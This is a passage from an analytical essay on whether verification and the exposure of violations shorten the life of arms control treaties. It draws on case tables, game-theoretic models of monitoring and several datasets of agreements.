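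This argument is better supported than the strong claim, at least for New START, but its implications for how long treaties last are less certain. The Biden administration had expected Putin to announce a complete withdrawal in February 2023. By suspending verification instead, he could show his anger while keeping the limits, and the treaty lasted as long as its text allowed. Nobody can say whether he would have left the treaty alone or withdrawn from it if there had been no inspections to refuse, but the option to refuse them did not demonstrably shorten the treaty's life.

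The damage to verification is much clearer. Under New START, each side missed roughly 100 inspections between March 2020 and February 2026, and the United States could no longer say with confidence whether Russia was within the warhead limit. In Iran, the loss of monitoring after 2021 left gaps in inspectors' knowledge of centrifuge production that later access could not easily fill.

One response is to design agreements that need no on-site visits. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes that countries open silo doors as satellites pass overhead and expose the warheads on some missiles so that they can be counted in the images. The images could not show whether a displayed warhead was real, but they would set an upper limit on the number. The scheme would avoid arguments over inspectors' visas and flights. During a dispute, a government could still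 keep its silo doors shut, although the other side's satellites would continue to photograph the silos.

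## When an exposed violation ends an agreement

In the cases so far, another party or an inspectorate noticed 14 violations. Only two led to the end of an agreement, and inspectors had not uncovered anything hidden in either case. American intelligence found Russia's 9M729 missile, and Iran itself announced most of its breaches of the 2015 nuclear deal. The table groups the violations by what ended as a result. Each date is for the formal finding or, if that came too late to matter, the main public accusation.

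| Violation | Who noticed it, and how | Public charge | What followed, and how long after the charge | What ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's 9M729 missile (INF Treaty) | US intelligence, by secret means | 2014 | The US withdrew after 5 years | The treaty |
| Iran's excess uranium (2015 deal) | Iran announced it, inspectors measured it | 2019 | UN sanctions returned after 6 years | What was left of the deal |
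| Russia's flight restrictions (Open Skies) | Visiting crews, whose routes Russia refused | 2018 | The US withdrew after about 2½ years | US membership, then Russia's |
| North Korea's uranium enrichment (NPT) | US intelligence | 2002 | North Korea left after 3 months | One membership |
| North Korea's plutonium (NPT) | Inspectors' samples and US satellites | 1993 | North Korea gave notice after a month, then suspended it | Ordinary inspections |
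| Iran's secret nuclear work (NPT) | An exile group, then inspectors' samples | 2005 | Iran cut access after about 5 months | The broader inspections |
| Iran's undeclared sites (NPT) | Inspectors' samples and Israeli intelligence | 2025 | Israel and the US bombed Iran, which cut access within weeks | Most inspections |
| Chemical attacks in Syria (Chemical Weapons Convention) | International investigators | 2016 | Russia vetoed the investigators' renewal after about a year | The investigating body |
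| Russia's refusal of inspections (New START) | US officials, whose requests Russia refused | 2023 | Russia suspended the treaty within weeks | Most data exchange |
| Soviet germ weapons (Biological Weapons Convention) | US intelligence, émigrés and defectors | 1984 | Russia admitted the programme after 8 years | Nothing |
| Krasnoyarsk radar (ABM Treaty) | US satellites | 1984 | Moscow agreed to demolish it after almost 6 years | Nothing |
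| Iran's extra heavy water (2015 deal) | Inspectors' measurements | 2016 | Iran corrected it within weeks | Nothing |
| Russia's RS-24 missile (START) | Russia declared it as a new type | None | The parties agreed on a distinguishing mark | Nothing |
| Italy's overweight cruiser (Washington naval treaty) | British dockyard staff | None | Britain apparently made no protest | Nothing |

"Nothing" means nothing ended because of the exposure. The ABM Treaty ended later, and the United States left the Iran deal, but both happened for other reasons.

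Accused governments reacted much faster than their accusers. North Korea, Iran and Russia left a treaty or cut off access five times, always within six months of the charge. Accusers took two and a half to six years to leave the INF and Open Skies treaties or to restore sanctions on Iran. This makes sense, because a government with something to hide has to act before inspectors see more, while an accuser can usually wait. But the short gaps make exposure look more important than it was. Iran cut access in 2025 after two countries had bombed it, and Russia suspended New START in the middle of a war.

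When inspectors helped expose a violation, the usual result was that they lost access, not that the treaty ended. Who found the violation does little to predict whether a treaty survives. American intelligence found both the 9M729 missile, whose discovery preceded the end of the INF Treaty, and the Krasnoyarsk radar, which the Soviet Union tore down. The Open Skies Treaty comes closest to supporting the claim that verification shortens the life of treaties by exposing violations, but only two of its 34 members left.

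These rows do not show how often exposed violations end agreements, because they cover disputes that became well known. Governments probably settled or ignored many others as quietly as they did the RS-24.

### Iklé's question

In a *Foreign Affairs* article of January 1961, Fred Iklé asked what happens after a violation is detected. Most of the debate on arms control at the time was about how to catch violations of a proposed nuclear test ban. Iklé argued that the risk of detection alone would not deter a government that thought it could discourage, evade or absorb the response. In an earlier study for the RAND Corporation, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) considered four consequences for a violator: world opinion's reaction, the injured country's political reaction, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without the treaty, and measures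 that go further.

Iklé expected little from world opinion because, he wrote, "memory is so short". *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (Roberts 2001) reports that Iklé also thought restoring the military balance would do little to deter cheating, because a country that cheats gains if it escapes detection and, if caught, ends up no worse off than without a treaty. Iklé called this "heads you lose, tails we're even". He therefore wanted the injured country to show it was ready to spend more on arms and risk a faster arms race.

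To restore the military balance after a violation, the injured country usually has to build what the treaty forbids, so it has to leave. The threat to do this may prevent cheating, but carrying it out ends the treaty. The United States responded this way to Russia's 9M729 missile, testing a similar missile soon after the INF Treaty ended. Russia was left roughly where it would have been with no treaty, as Iklé would have expected. Leaving the Biological Weapons Convention would not have helped the United States restore a military balance, because it did not want germ weapons.

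The Krasnoyarsk radar fits less well with Iklé's doubt that political pressure would work without military sanctions. The United States imposed no military penalty for the radar, and Moscow gave it up largely because it wanted START.

Roberts points out that Iklé was writing about a world of two rivals, whereas by 2001 most arms control agreements had many members. A violation may threaten only a few members. Middle Eastern members of the NPT showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian members showed little in Iraq's. This indifference helps explain why large treaties survive exposure, since most members have no reason to leave. They also have little reason to make the violator comply.

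### Why an enforcer might hide a violation

Iklé asked how a country should respond to a violation it has detected. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson (2018) ask why that country would reveal the violation at all. Their formal model has three countries. The enforcer supports the rules and has the best intelligence. The potential violator may want a banned weapon badly or only slightly. The third country represents the other members and cannot see what the violator is doing.

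The violator first decides whether to cheat. If it does, the enforcer sees this, learns how severely it can punish the violator, and either publishes the evidence or hides it. If the enforcer publishes the evidence, the violator can either give up its programme and escape punishment or keep it and be punished. The third state then decides whether to break the rules as well.

Publicity can push the third state towards cheating in two ways. Under the threat mechanism, it learns that a neighbour or enemy is acquiring a dangerous weapon, and arms itself in defence. Under the pessimism mechanism, it learns that compliance is lower than it believed, and concludes that other states care less about the rule than they claim, so breaking the rule would do less harm to its own reputation. This can happen even if the violator is far away and harmless. The effect should be small when nearly all other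 states comply, or when all states already assume that cheating is common.

The enforcer would rather have one violator than two, and hiding evidence carries a small cost. Its best choice therefore depends on two estimates.

| | Violator would stop if exposed | Violator would not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Others unlikely to copy it | Publish | Publish |
| Others likely to copy it | Publish | Hide |

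An enforcer has reason to hide a violation only if it cannot reverse the violation and other states would copy it. If publicity would make the violator stop, a third state would have nothing to fear or copy. If other states would comply anyway, the enforcer gains nothing by staying silent and could be embarrassed later.

### What American officials did

Carnegie and Carson tested this on 13 secret nuclear weapons programmes. They used declassified American documents to judge whether American officials expected each government to give way and feared that others would follow. The American choice to hide or publicise what it knew matched the model in all 13 cases. The United States hid what it knew about Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and, before 1990, Iraq. It publicised the programmes of Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Taiwan and, after 1990, Iraq.

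By 1969 American officials had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon and would not give it up. They feared that Egypt and Syria would ask for Soviet nuclear protection or eventually seek their own weapons. State Department planners added that other countries capable of building nuclear weapons would be less likely to sign the new NPT. In July Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, told President Nixon that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". That September Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir agreed to keep Israel's status secret. The *New York Times* reported on the weapons the next year, but neither government confirmed the story.

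Brazil was just as unlikely to yield. A 1983 American intelligence estimate predicted that it would keep resisting pressure. But the country most likely to imitate it was Argentina. The two had been talking about nuclear matters since 1967, and neither expected the other to build a bomb. The United States therefore saw less danger in publicity.

US officials feared that other countries would imitate South Korea, but thought they could stop its nuclear weapons programme. They had discovered it by 1975 and threatened to withhold loans for South Korea's nuclear industry and $225 million a year in military aid. They also leaked the story to newspapers, because they thought it unwise to criticise an ally openly. South Korea gave up talks on a plant to extract plutonium in January 1976 and suspended the weapons programme that December.

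Carnegie and Carson argue against the simpler explanation that Washington protected its friends. India and Iraq were not allies, they point out, and American views of countries such as South Africa and Pakistan changed a good deal over the period. They concede that any of several explanations could account for Pakistan's case. The documents are fairly good evidence that officials hid nuclear programmes because they feared other countries would copy them, and a 1975 CIA study recommended delaying "successive nuclear debuts" for much the same reason. They are weaker evidence that the officials were right, because nobody knows who would have copied Israel after an official announcement. Of the five countries whose programmes the United States hid, only Iraq was breaking the NPT. The other four were outside the treaty at the time, but Carnegie and Carson count them because governments treated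 the rule against new nuclear powers as universal.

### The cost of silence

If an enforcer sometimes hides violations, other states can be less sure that its silence means everyone is complying. Suppose complying leaves the third state better off by 2 if its neighbour is honest and worse off by 2 if its neighbour is secretly arming. It will comply as long as it thinks the chance of a hidden violation is below one half. Each time it discovers that the enforcer concealed something, it raises that estimate, and it may eventually arm against a neighbour that has done nothing wrong. Carnegie and Carson note that an enforcer cannot solve this problem by promising to publish everything, because it would be tempted to break the promise in the next dangerous case.

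Carnegie and Carson suggest using an international inspectorate, which has less freedom than a national government to conceal violations. After the 1991 Gulf War, other governments learned how far Iraq's programme had advanced and that the United States had concealed what it knew. Carnegie and Carson think this may have contributed to the decision to give nuclear inspectors more powers. But an inspectorate would also publish violations that are dangerous to reveal, so relying on either an inspectorate or national governments carries risks in some cases.

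The pair's 2020 book offers a partial solution. The book examines how 106 international organisations handle sensitive information, according to *Briefly Noted* (2021), a review in a journal of international ethics. Governments share more intelligence with organisations that can keep it confidential, and inspectors can then act on it without revealing its source. But the main supplier of intelligence can influence whom the inspectors pursue. For example, according to the review, American tips led nuclear inspectors to scrutinise Iran more than Pakistan.

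### Whether exposure spreads cheating

The cases show little sign of the chain reaction that American officials feared. No member is known to have started a germ weapons programme because Yeltsin admitted the Soviet one. North Korea's 2006 bomb test left no doubt about its violation, but Japan and South Korea stayed in the NPT. No other member has withdrawn since North Korea did, although the treaty is under strain. *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (Flatoff, Liang and Clarke, 2026) reports that members failed to reach agreement at this year's review.

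Selection could explain some of this calm. If governments hide the violations that others would copy, the ones that are exposed will mostly be less likely to spread. But that explanation applies only to violations that an enforcer was able to hide. Émigrés and defectors revealed much of the Soviet germ programme, an exile group revealed Iran's enrichment plant, and North Korea announced its own test. None of these disclosures led to a wave of departures. The threat mechanism probably works more slowly than the model assumes, or alliances weaken it, as American protection does for Japan and South Korea.

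The model also leaves out withdrawal, the response that ended the INF Treaty, because its enforcer can only punish a violation or keep quiet about it. In a two-party treaty, a violation threatens the same country that detects it, so the threat mechanism can operate without a third state. The American silence about the 9M729 before 2014 also did not follow the model's logic, since there was no other party to copy Russia.

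### Monitoring in repeated games

Economists have studied a similar problem in cartels, whose members agree to keep prices high but are tempted to undercut one another. No court will enforce the agreement, just as no court can force a great power to keep a treaty. Economists usually model this as a repeated game, in which the same parties face the same choice again and again. They cooperate because cheating today would lose them the others' cooperation later.

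*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that cannot see how much their rivals sell. They see only the market price, which falls if a firm cheats or if demand is weak. They agree that whenever the price drops below a set level, they will all compete fiercely for a fixed period and then cooperate again. Under this rule nobody cheats, yet price wars still break out whenever demand is weak enough. The firms may know that nobody cheated, but they have to punish anyway, because firms would cheat if they expected the punishment always to be waived.

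Better information should reduce this waste. Kandori (1992) proved in *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* that more accurate signals expand the range of outcomes the parties can sustain. One signal is more accurate than another if adding random errors to it would reproduce the other. The proof applies to signals that everyone sees. Intuitively, extra accuracy cannot hurt the parties because they can always agree to ignore some of the detail.

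A small example applies both ideas to a treaty. Two states each gain 2 a year if both comply and nothing if both cheat, as if there were no treaty. A state that cheats alone gains an extra 3 that year. Both states value a benefit next year at 90 per cent of the same benefit this year. Each year, the probability that a suspicious satellite picture or inspection result raises an alarm is *f* if both comply and *h* if one cheats. Any alarm ends the treaty for good.

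While both states comply, the treaty is worth *V* = 2 / (1 − 0.9(1 − *f*)) to each. Cheating for one year raises the chance of an alarm from *f* to *h*, so a state that cheats expects to lose 0.9(*h* − *f*)*V* in future benefits. A state complies if that loss is at least as large as its extra gain from cheating.

| | No checks | Rough checks | Good checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a false alarm (*f*) | 0% | 10% | 2% |
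| Yearly chance of an alarm if one state cheats (*h*) | 0% | 50% | 80% |
| Largest extra gain the threat can deter | 0 | 3.8 | 11.9 |
| Do the states comply? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chance the treaty lasts 20 years | 100% | 12% | 67% |
| Same, with the mildest response that still deters | Not applicable | 25% | 91% |

The treaty without checks never ends, because nothing can raise an alarm, but both states cheat from the start. Rough checks make them comply, but a false alarm will probably end the treaty. Good checks reduce the number of false alarms and also let the states be more forgiving. To deter cheating, the states have to end the treaty after two out of every three alarms with rough checks, but after only two out of every nine with good checks.

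In this example, moving from rough to good checks shortens a treaty's life only when a state wants the banned weapon so much that even good checks cannot deter it. If one state's extra gain from cheating is 13, it cheats at once, and the treaty lasts an average of two years with rough checks and 1.25 years with good ones. If the gain is 8, good checks deter cheating and rough ones do not, so moving to good checks raises the average life from two years to 50. Adding checks to a treaty that had none always shortens its life, because without them the treaty never ends, even while both states cheat.

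### When more information hurts

Kandori's result can fail when each party receives private information. *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) separates three effects of greater openness. Openness makes cheating easier to detect and helps the group adapt its plan to current conditions, but it also helps each member choose the best time and place to cheat.

The paper illustrates the danger with two sellers who must each bring either ice cream or umbrellas to a park. If neither knows the weather, one brings ice cream and the other umbrellas, and they share the market peacefully. If both hear the forecast, they bring the same product and undercut each other. The paper then considers a cartel that gives each firm its own home market. A firm notices immediately if a rival sells in its territory, so data on the rival's sales at home would not help it detect cheating. But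 the data would show when the rival's market is worth entering, so more openness makes this cartel harder to sustain.

Real cartels have taken the precaution of hiding information from their own members. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe graphite producers who passed around a calculator, each secretly adding its own sales, so that everyone saw only the total. In *The Value of Privacy in Cartels*, Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner study a bidding ring that, when it feared defection, hid the planned winning bid from everyone but the chosen winner, which made the bid harder to undercut.

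*Greater Disclosure Harms Cartels* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2015) summarises a study that found international cartels broke down earlier where firms had to disclose more about their finances. This only loosely resembles the claim about treaties, because a cartel has to hide from customers and regulators as well as watch its own members, while a treaty is public and legal.

In arms control, the equivalent danger is that inspections reveal weaknesses the visitor can exploit. Pompeo raised this danger when he complained that Russia used Open Skies images to choose targets. But the theorem assumes that parties can already detect cheating without the extra information, which is seldom true of hidden weapons. Even among cartels, the harmful result is far from general. *Asymptotic Value of Monitoring Structures in Stochastic Games* (2023) reviews several exceptions to Kandori's rule and finds that better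 public signals help when the parties are patient enough. For most treaties, the gain in detection probably outweighs the help to cheats.

### Repeated games and the treaty record

None of the 14 violations looks like a false alarm that ended a treaty. The INF Treaty would be an exception if Ritter's innocent explanation of the 9M729 were right, but that is unlikely. Governments also made weak accusations, such as the "yellow rain" charge, without withdrawing from any treaty. Unlike the firms in the model, governments can investigate an alarm before responding, and they usually spend years doing so.

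Examples of temporary punishment are easier to find. Disputes over access stopped regular Open Skies flights in 2018, and the flights resumed the next year, much like the temporary price wars in Green and Porter's model of cartels. After Russia stopped sending New START data in 2023, the United States withheld its own data and called the step reversible. Neither side resumed sharing data before the treaty expired, so the threat of losing US data evidently did not matter enough to Moscow.

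These cases give some support to Kandori's emphasis on shared signals. Both sides could see where the Krasnoyarsk radar stood, and both sides in the heavy water case accepted the inspectors' figures. The violator corrected the breach each time. The United States kept its evidence on the 9M729 secret, and Russia never admitted a breach. Open Skies is an exception. Everyone knew which flights Russia had refused, but that did not help because the parties disagreed about what the treaty allowed and one of them was losing interest in it.

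### The most dangerous conditions

Theory and cases suggest that exposure is most likely to end an agreement when the treaty has two parties, cheating brings a large military gain, the violator cannot correct the breach in a way others can confirm, and a party already wants to leave.

| Case | Two parties | Large military gain | Hard to correct | A party wanted to leave | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
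| 9M729 missile | Yes | Moderate | Yes | Yes, both | Treaty ended |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Yes | No | No | Some US officials | Radar demolished |
| Open Skies restrictions | No | No | No | Yes, the US | The US left |
| North Korea's plutonium | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Notice, then suspension |
| Soviet germ weapons | No | Uncertain | Yes | No | Nobody left |

A two-party treaty ends if either party leaves, so exposing a violation could end the whole agreement. But such a treaty can also be easier to enforce, as in the radar dispute, so exposure does not necessarily end it.

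When cheating promises a large gain, it is harder to deter and the victim has less time to respond. Washington could wait for years over an unfinished radar, but waiting was harder when Russia was deploying a missile.

Some breaches are much easier to undo verifiably than others. Satellites could confirm that the radar was coming down, and inspectors could weigh the heavy water that Iran shipped abroad. But Russia could not have proved the 9M729 missile's range by displaying it, and North Korea could have accounted for its plutonium only by admitting that its declaration was false. A violator that cannot easily prove it has stopped gains little by stopping, and under Carnegie and Carson's model, such cases are also the riskiest to publicise.

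The explanation that fits the outcomes best is that a party already wanted to leave. That was true when the INF Treaty ended and when the United States left Open Skies, but not for the Biological Weapons Convention. This reasoning can become circular, because it is easy to decide afterwards that whoever left had always wanted to. For the INF Treaty there is independent evidence, since Russia spoke of leaving in 2007 and Bolton argued for it in 2011. For Open Skies, the Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* noted in 2020 that the administration accusing others of violations was also dismantling American arms control commitments. The radar case is a partial exception, because Reagan stayed in the ABM Treaty even though some of his officials wanted a way out.

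Five cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, especially since some of the conditions were drawn from those cases. Iran may provide another test. Its breaches would be militarily valuable and are hard to correct, but the NPT has many members, and Tehran has not decided to leave. On 12 November 2026 the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader, called for a review of Iran's membership in the NPT. According to Xinhua, the clerics cited enemies' repeated threats against Iran's nuclear capability and said Iran could no longer place its hopes in the international bodies responsible. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported the next day that the American midterm elections seemed to have made another full-scale attack less likely for the time being.

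## What data on many agreements show

The main datasets on arms control do not show that verification shortens the life of agreements. One study found that unverified agreements tend to last longer, but the result depends on a single entry in its data. Scores published in 2026 suggest a similar pattern, because the four agreements rated most closely verified have all ended. But those four had few parties and put limits on weapons that governments valued, and most had planned end dates.

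### Long-lived agreements without verification

Budlong began with 48 agreements listed by the political scientist Sarah Kreps and kept the 29 that had taken effect, 17 of which had no verification. She recorded whether each had a way of settling disputes, verification, at least one nuclear-armed party, and provisions for transferring technology. Because she recorded verification only as yes or no, a clause about satellites counted as much as resident inspectors. She called an agreement "long" if it had lasted more than 24 years.

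She used qualitative comparative analysis, grouping agreements by their combination of features and looking for the simplest rule that identifies the long-lived combinations. She found that an agreement lasts if it has a dispute body, lacks verification or includes a nuclear-armed state. She considers the link between a lack of verification and long life the most interesting result, but says her method cannot show that one causes the other.

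An agreement satisfies such a rule if it has any one of the listed features, so it fails only if it is verified, has no dispute body and includes no nuclear-armed state. Of the 29 agreements, only Mongolia's status as a nuclear-weapon-free zone, which Budlong dates from 2000, fits that description. It was 21 years old when she wrote, so it could not have counted as long-lasting. Without Mongolia, the rule would not have needed to include verification.

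The age of the agreements distorts the other results too. All seven agreements that Budlong counts as short took effect in 1997 or later, and she acknowledges that excluding them would leave only long ones. Her measure of long life therefore mostly reflects when an agreement began. Her data also include several entries that are not treaties, such as a Security Council resolution and two voluntary groups that coordinate export controls.

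A direct comparison of the two most common combinations points the other way.

| | Verified, with a dispute body and a nuclear-armed party | Unverified, with a nuclear-armed party but no dispute body |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements | 8 | 9 |
| Long | 7 (88%) | 6 (67%) |
| Short | Trilateral test-ban talks | Lahore Declaration, Proliferation Security Initiative, Security Council Resolution 1540 |

The dataset's only short-lived verified agreement appears to be an error. The dataset records it as taking effect in 1997, but the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union held talks on a complete nuclear test ban from 1977 to 1980 and never concluded a treaty.

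A coding choice also raises the verified group's share of long agreements, because Budlong treats an agreement with a successor as still in force. START and the 1972 interim agreement on offensive missiles therefore count as long, although their own terms were only 15 and five years. Counting those terms instead would leave five of the eight verified agreements long, or 63 per cent, close to the unverified group's 67 per cent. The INF Treaty, which people cite as a treaty that verification shortened, counts as long under either rule because it lasted 31 years.

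### The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty

Nelson (2013), in *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control*, used the Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty of 1990, another of Budlong's long-lived verified agreements, to argue that intrusive checks help agreements last. She assembled data on about 43 negotiations and agreements from 1945 to 2010, including talks that failed. Negotiators often keep an agreement narrow and short to reduce their risks, and she found that such agreements are easier to reach but less durable. In her account, agreements last longer if they contain a wide range of terms, including exchanges of information and visits that keep reassuring the parties as circumstances change.

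The CFE Treaty allowed NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact 20,000 tanks each between the Atlantic and the Urals, and also limited artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Members exchanged detailed data every year and inspected one another's bases. By the end of 1995 they had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons.

Two early disputes over compliance did not end the treaty. Shortly after signing it, the Soviet Union claimed that three army divisions it had transferred to the navy were exempt from the limits. Western governments held up ratification, and Moscow agreed in June 1991 to count the equipment. In 1995 Russia, which was fighting in Chechnya, openly exceeded the limits for its northern and southern flanks. The members responded the next year by redrawing the flank zones and giving Russia more time to comply.

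The treaty broke down over matters that inspectors could not settle. In 1999 the members signed an updated version to replace limits set for two blocs, one of which had dissolved. NATO countries refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended the original treaty in December 2007, citing this refusal and NATO's enlargement, and stopped accepting inspections. The United States and its allies stopped sending Russia data in 2011. Russia gave notice of withdrawal in June 2023 and left that November, and NATO members then suspended the treaty.

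Nelson finished her dissertation almost six years after Russia's suspension, and she accepts that such steps raised questions about the treaty's future usefulness. Still, it was generous to call the treaty an "enduring success" by then. It lasted 31 years if measured to Russia's withdrawal, but all its main parties were applying it for only 15 of those years. Its history is poor evidence for the strong claim, because no newly discovered violation caused the breakdown. But it does weaken Nelson's argument, since inspections were not enough to keep Russia in the treaty.

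### Inspections and success in Europe

In *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*, Lippert (2025) scored 19 agreements, or groups of similar agreements, that have limited non-nuclear forces in Europe since 1918. He mainly asked whether agreements work better when members delegate more tasks, such as monitoring and judging compliance, to a joint body or an international organisation. He counted an agreement as successful if it lasted and its members did not go to war over its subject. He gave the CFE Treaty half marks.

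Differences in delegation alone account for only about 12 per cent of the variation in the success scores (r² = 0.12). Lippert's figures also allow a rough comparison of agreements with and without inspections. His scores cover only inspections by an agreement's own body, so the table below adds the INF and CFE treaties, whose members inspected one another.

| Outcome | With inspections (10) | Without inspections (9) |
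|---|---|---|
| Success | 5 | 4 |
| Partial success | 4 | 2 |
| Failure | 1 | 3 |

The agreements with inspections did slightly better, but scoring two or three of them differently would remove the difference, and some of the scores are open to dispute. For example, the 2008 ceasefire between Russia and Georgia counts as a success because the fighting has not resumed, but Russia never pulled its troops back to their pre-war positions as the ceasefire required.

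Neutral countries matter far more in Lippert's data. Eight of the nine agreements that involved a neutral country succeeded, compared with one of the ten without one. Three of those successes had no monitoring body: the agreements that demilitarised the Spitsbergen islands in the Arctic and the Åland islands in the Baltic, and the one that regulated warships in the Turkish Straits. A neutral guarantor can settle disputes and make a breach more embarrassing. But these three agreements also covered small areas where most members had little reason to station forces, so the guarantors may be only part of the reason they succeeded.

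### How datasets count violations

How long an agreement survived is fairly easy to establish, but data on compliance depend on what outsiders discover. For *Governing Insecurity* (2019), Reddie built a dataset to test how four features of arms control agreements affect compliance: type, membership, verification and whether there is an end date. According to Budlong, he found a substantial risk of violation both in agreements without verification and in those with the strictest verification, which allows challenge inspections. She suggests there may be a "goldilocks" level of verification between the two.

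The result for unverified agreements is more convincing than the one for agreements with challenge inspections. Many violations of unverified agreements probably go undiscovered, so the true risk is presumably even higher than the record suggests. For agreements with challenge inspections, the record may overstate the risk, because closer checks find violations that would have stayed hidden elsewhere and create new duties that a party can break, as the flight rules in the Open Skies Treaty did.

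Challenge inspections are also most common in agreements with many members. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, examined 99 verification arrangements in 31 agreements. International bodies run only 21 per cent of the arrangements but nine of the 13 that involve challenge inspections. The more members a treaty has, the more likely it is that at least one of them cheats. If every member has a 2 per cent chance of ever cheating, a two-party treaty has a 4 per cent chance of containing a violator and a treaty with 190 members has a 98 per cent chance. A dataset that records only whether anyone broke the treaty would make the larger one look far worse, even though its members are just as honest. Reddie found no significant difference in compliance between two-party and larger agreements, which suggests that size isn't the whole explanation.

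Politics affects the record too. Ford observes that Moscow's record of violations closely follows the state of international relations, with more during the Cold War, fewer after it and more again recently. Moscow may have behaved better when relations were good, but American officials may also have been less willing to accuse it. A researcher using the 2010 US report on germ weapons could have marked Russia as innocent, while one using the 2025 report would mark it guilty for the same year.

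### Scores for verification

The largest recent effort to collect such data comes from Uppsala University in Sweden. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes a database of arms control agreements going back to 1817. In April 2026 about 60 researchers, students and arms control professionals spent two days analysing it. Their short reports are useful descriptions, but two days is too little time for a careful test of cause and effect.

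In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues sorted 128 agreements by their strongest form of oversight. In some, an independent body checks compliance, while in others members only report on themselves or only consult one another. Nearly 40 per cent have no oversight. This share doesn't measure how many weapons go unchecked, because a minor agreement counts as much as the NPT.

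They also found that governments concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Many verified agreements therefore date from the same brief period of good relations between Washington and Moscow. When those relations worsened, several of the agreements came under strain at the same time. Someone comparing them with older unverified treaties could easily blame inspections for strain that the worsening relations caused.

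*Trust but Quantify*, by a separate Uppsala team (Wan, Miars and colleagues), scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on how intensive their verification is. It gives the most weight to the number of verification methods and the depth of access, somewhat less to whether inspections start automatically and how many stages of a weapon's life they cover, and the least to the independence of the inspectors and provisions for national technical means.

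| Agreement | Score | Parties | Planned end date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| START | 58.69 | 2 at signing, later 5 | Yes | Expired in 2009 |
| New START | 56.84 | 2 | Yes | Expired in 2026 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 | 2 at signing | No | Ended in 2019 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 48.82 | 7 countries and the EU | For its main limits | US left in 2018, UN sanctions returned in 2025 |
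| Open Skies Treaty | 36.47 | 34 at its peak | No | In force without the US and Russia |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 | 188 | No | In force |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 | Nearly 60 | No | In force |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 | More than 90 | No | In force |

At first sight, this is the best statistical evidence for the weak claim that verified treaties end sooner. The four treaties with the highest scores have ended, and the three with the lowest survive. If four of the seven had ended at random, the chance of this exact split would have been 1 in 35.

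That calculation is valid only if the treaties are independent, and they are not. The United States and either Russia or the Soviet Union belonged to all four that ended. President Trump left the INF Treaty and the Iran deal, and let New START expire. These three endings partly reflect one president's views, so they should not count as three separate tests of verification. The seven treaties also come from the top and bottom of a list of 31. The NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which both have permanent inspectorates, remain in force.

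START's end hardly counts as a failure, because the treaty expired on schedule and New START soon replaced it. The surviving treaties limit weapons or places that most members had little interest in. The Seabed Treaty of 1971 bans nuclear weapons on the ocean floor, where submarines make fixed launchers largely pointless. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 keeps military bases off a continent that no country had armed.

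The Antarctic Treaty is also a reason to doubt the scores. It lets its main members send observers anywhere in Antarctica at any time, which is broader access than INF inspectors ever had. Yet it scores slightly below the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. The scores seem to reflect how elaborate a treaty's procedures are more than how much inspectors can see. If researchers classed the Antarctic Treaty as closely inspected, that group would gain one of the most durable agreements in the table, and the less inspected group would lose it.

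Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores mainly to political conditions. The United States and the Soviet Union could each demand strict checks from the other because they had similar forces and reasons to worry. Treaties with many members generally have weaker verification, even for equally dangerous weapons. According to Chennery and colleagues, the parties inspect one another in 58 of the 61 arrangements in two-party agreements, but in just over half of those in larger agreements. Verification and the number of parties are so closely linked that a small dataset can barely separate their effects.

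### When governments accept inspectors

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why verified and unverified treaties differ from the start. An inspection that shows whether a country is secretly arming may also reveal where its forces are weak. The other side needs enough access to trust the agreement, but too much access may make the inspected country easier to attack or coerce. An agreement is possible only if some level of access satisfies both sides.

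In their model, one state can arm secretly while another watches it. The watching state can offer better terms in return for restraint, and can resort to war, sanctions or an arms race if it detects cheating. For an agreement that relies on outside intelligence alone, the arming state will comply if

*δ*(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*))*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*.

The left side is what the state expects to lose by cheating. *S* is the value the agreement saves by avoiding conflict, *λ* is the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon, and *τ* is the chance that the other side detects work that has not yet succeeded. The right side is the temptation to cheat. *G* is the gain from having the weapon compared with being caught and punished, *k* is the cost of the work, and *δ* is the weight both states put on the next period.

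This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the effect of inspections, with *λ* at 0.3, *k* at 0.15 and *δ* at 0.9. The last two columns apply the same condition using the values for when the state is open to inspection.

| | Satellites only | Inspections that reveal only arming | Inspections that also reveal weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of detection (*τ*) | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| Value saved by the agreement (*S*) | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
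| Gain from the weapon (*G*) | 5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Expected loss from cheating | 0.92 | 1.42 | 1.07 |
| Temptation to cheat | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.34 |
| Does the agreement hold? | No | Yes | No |

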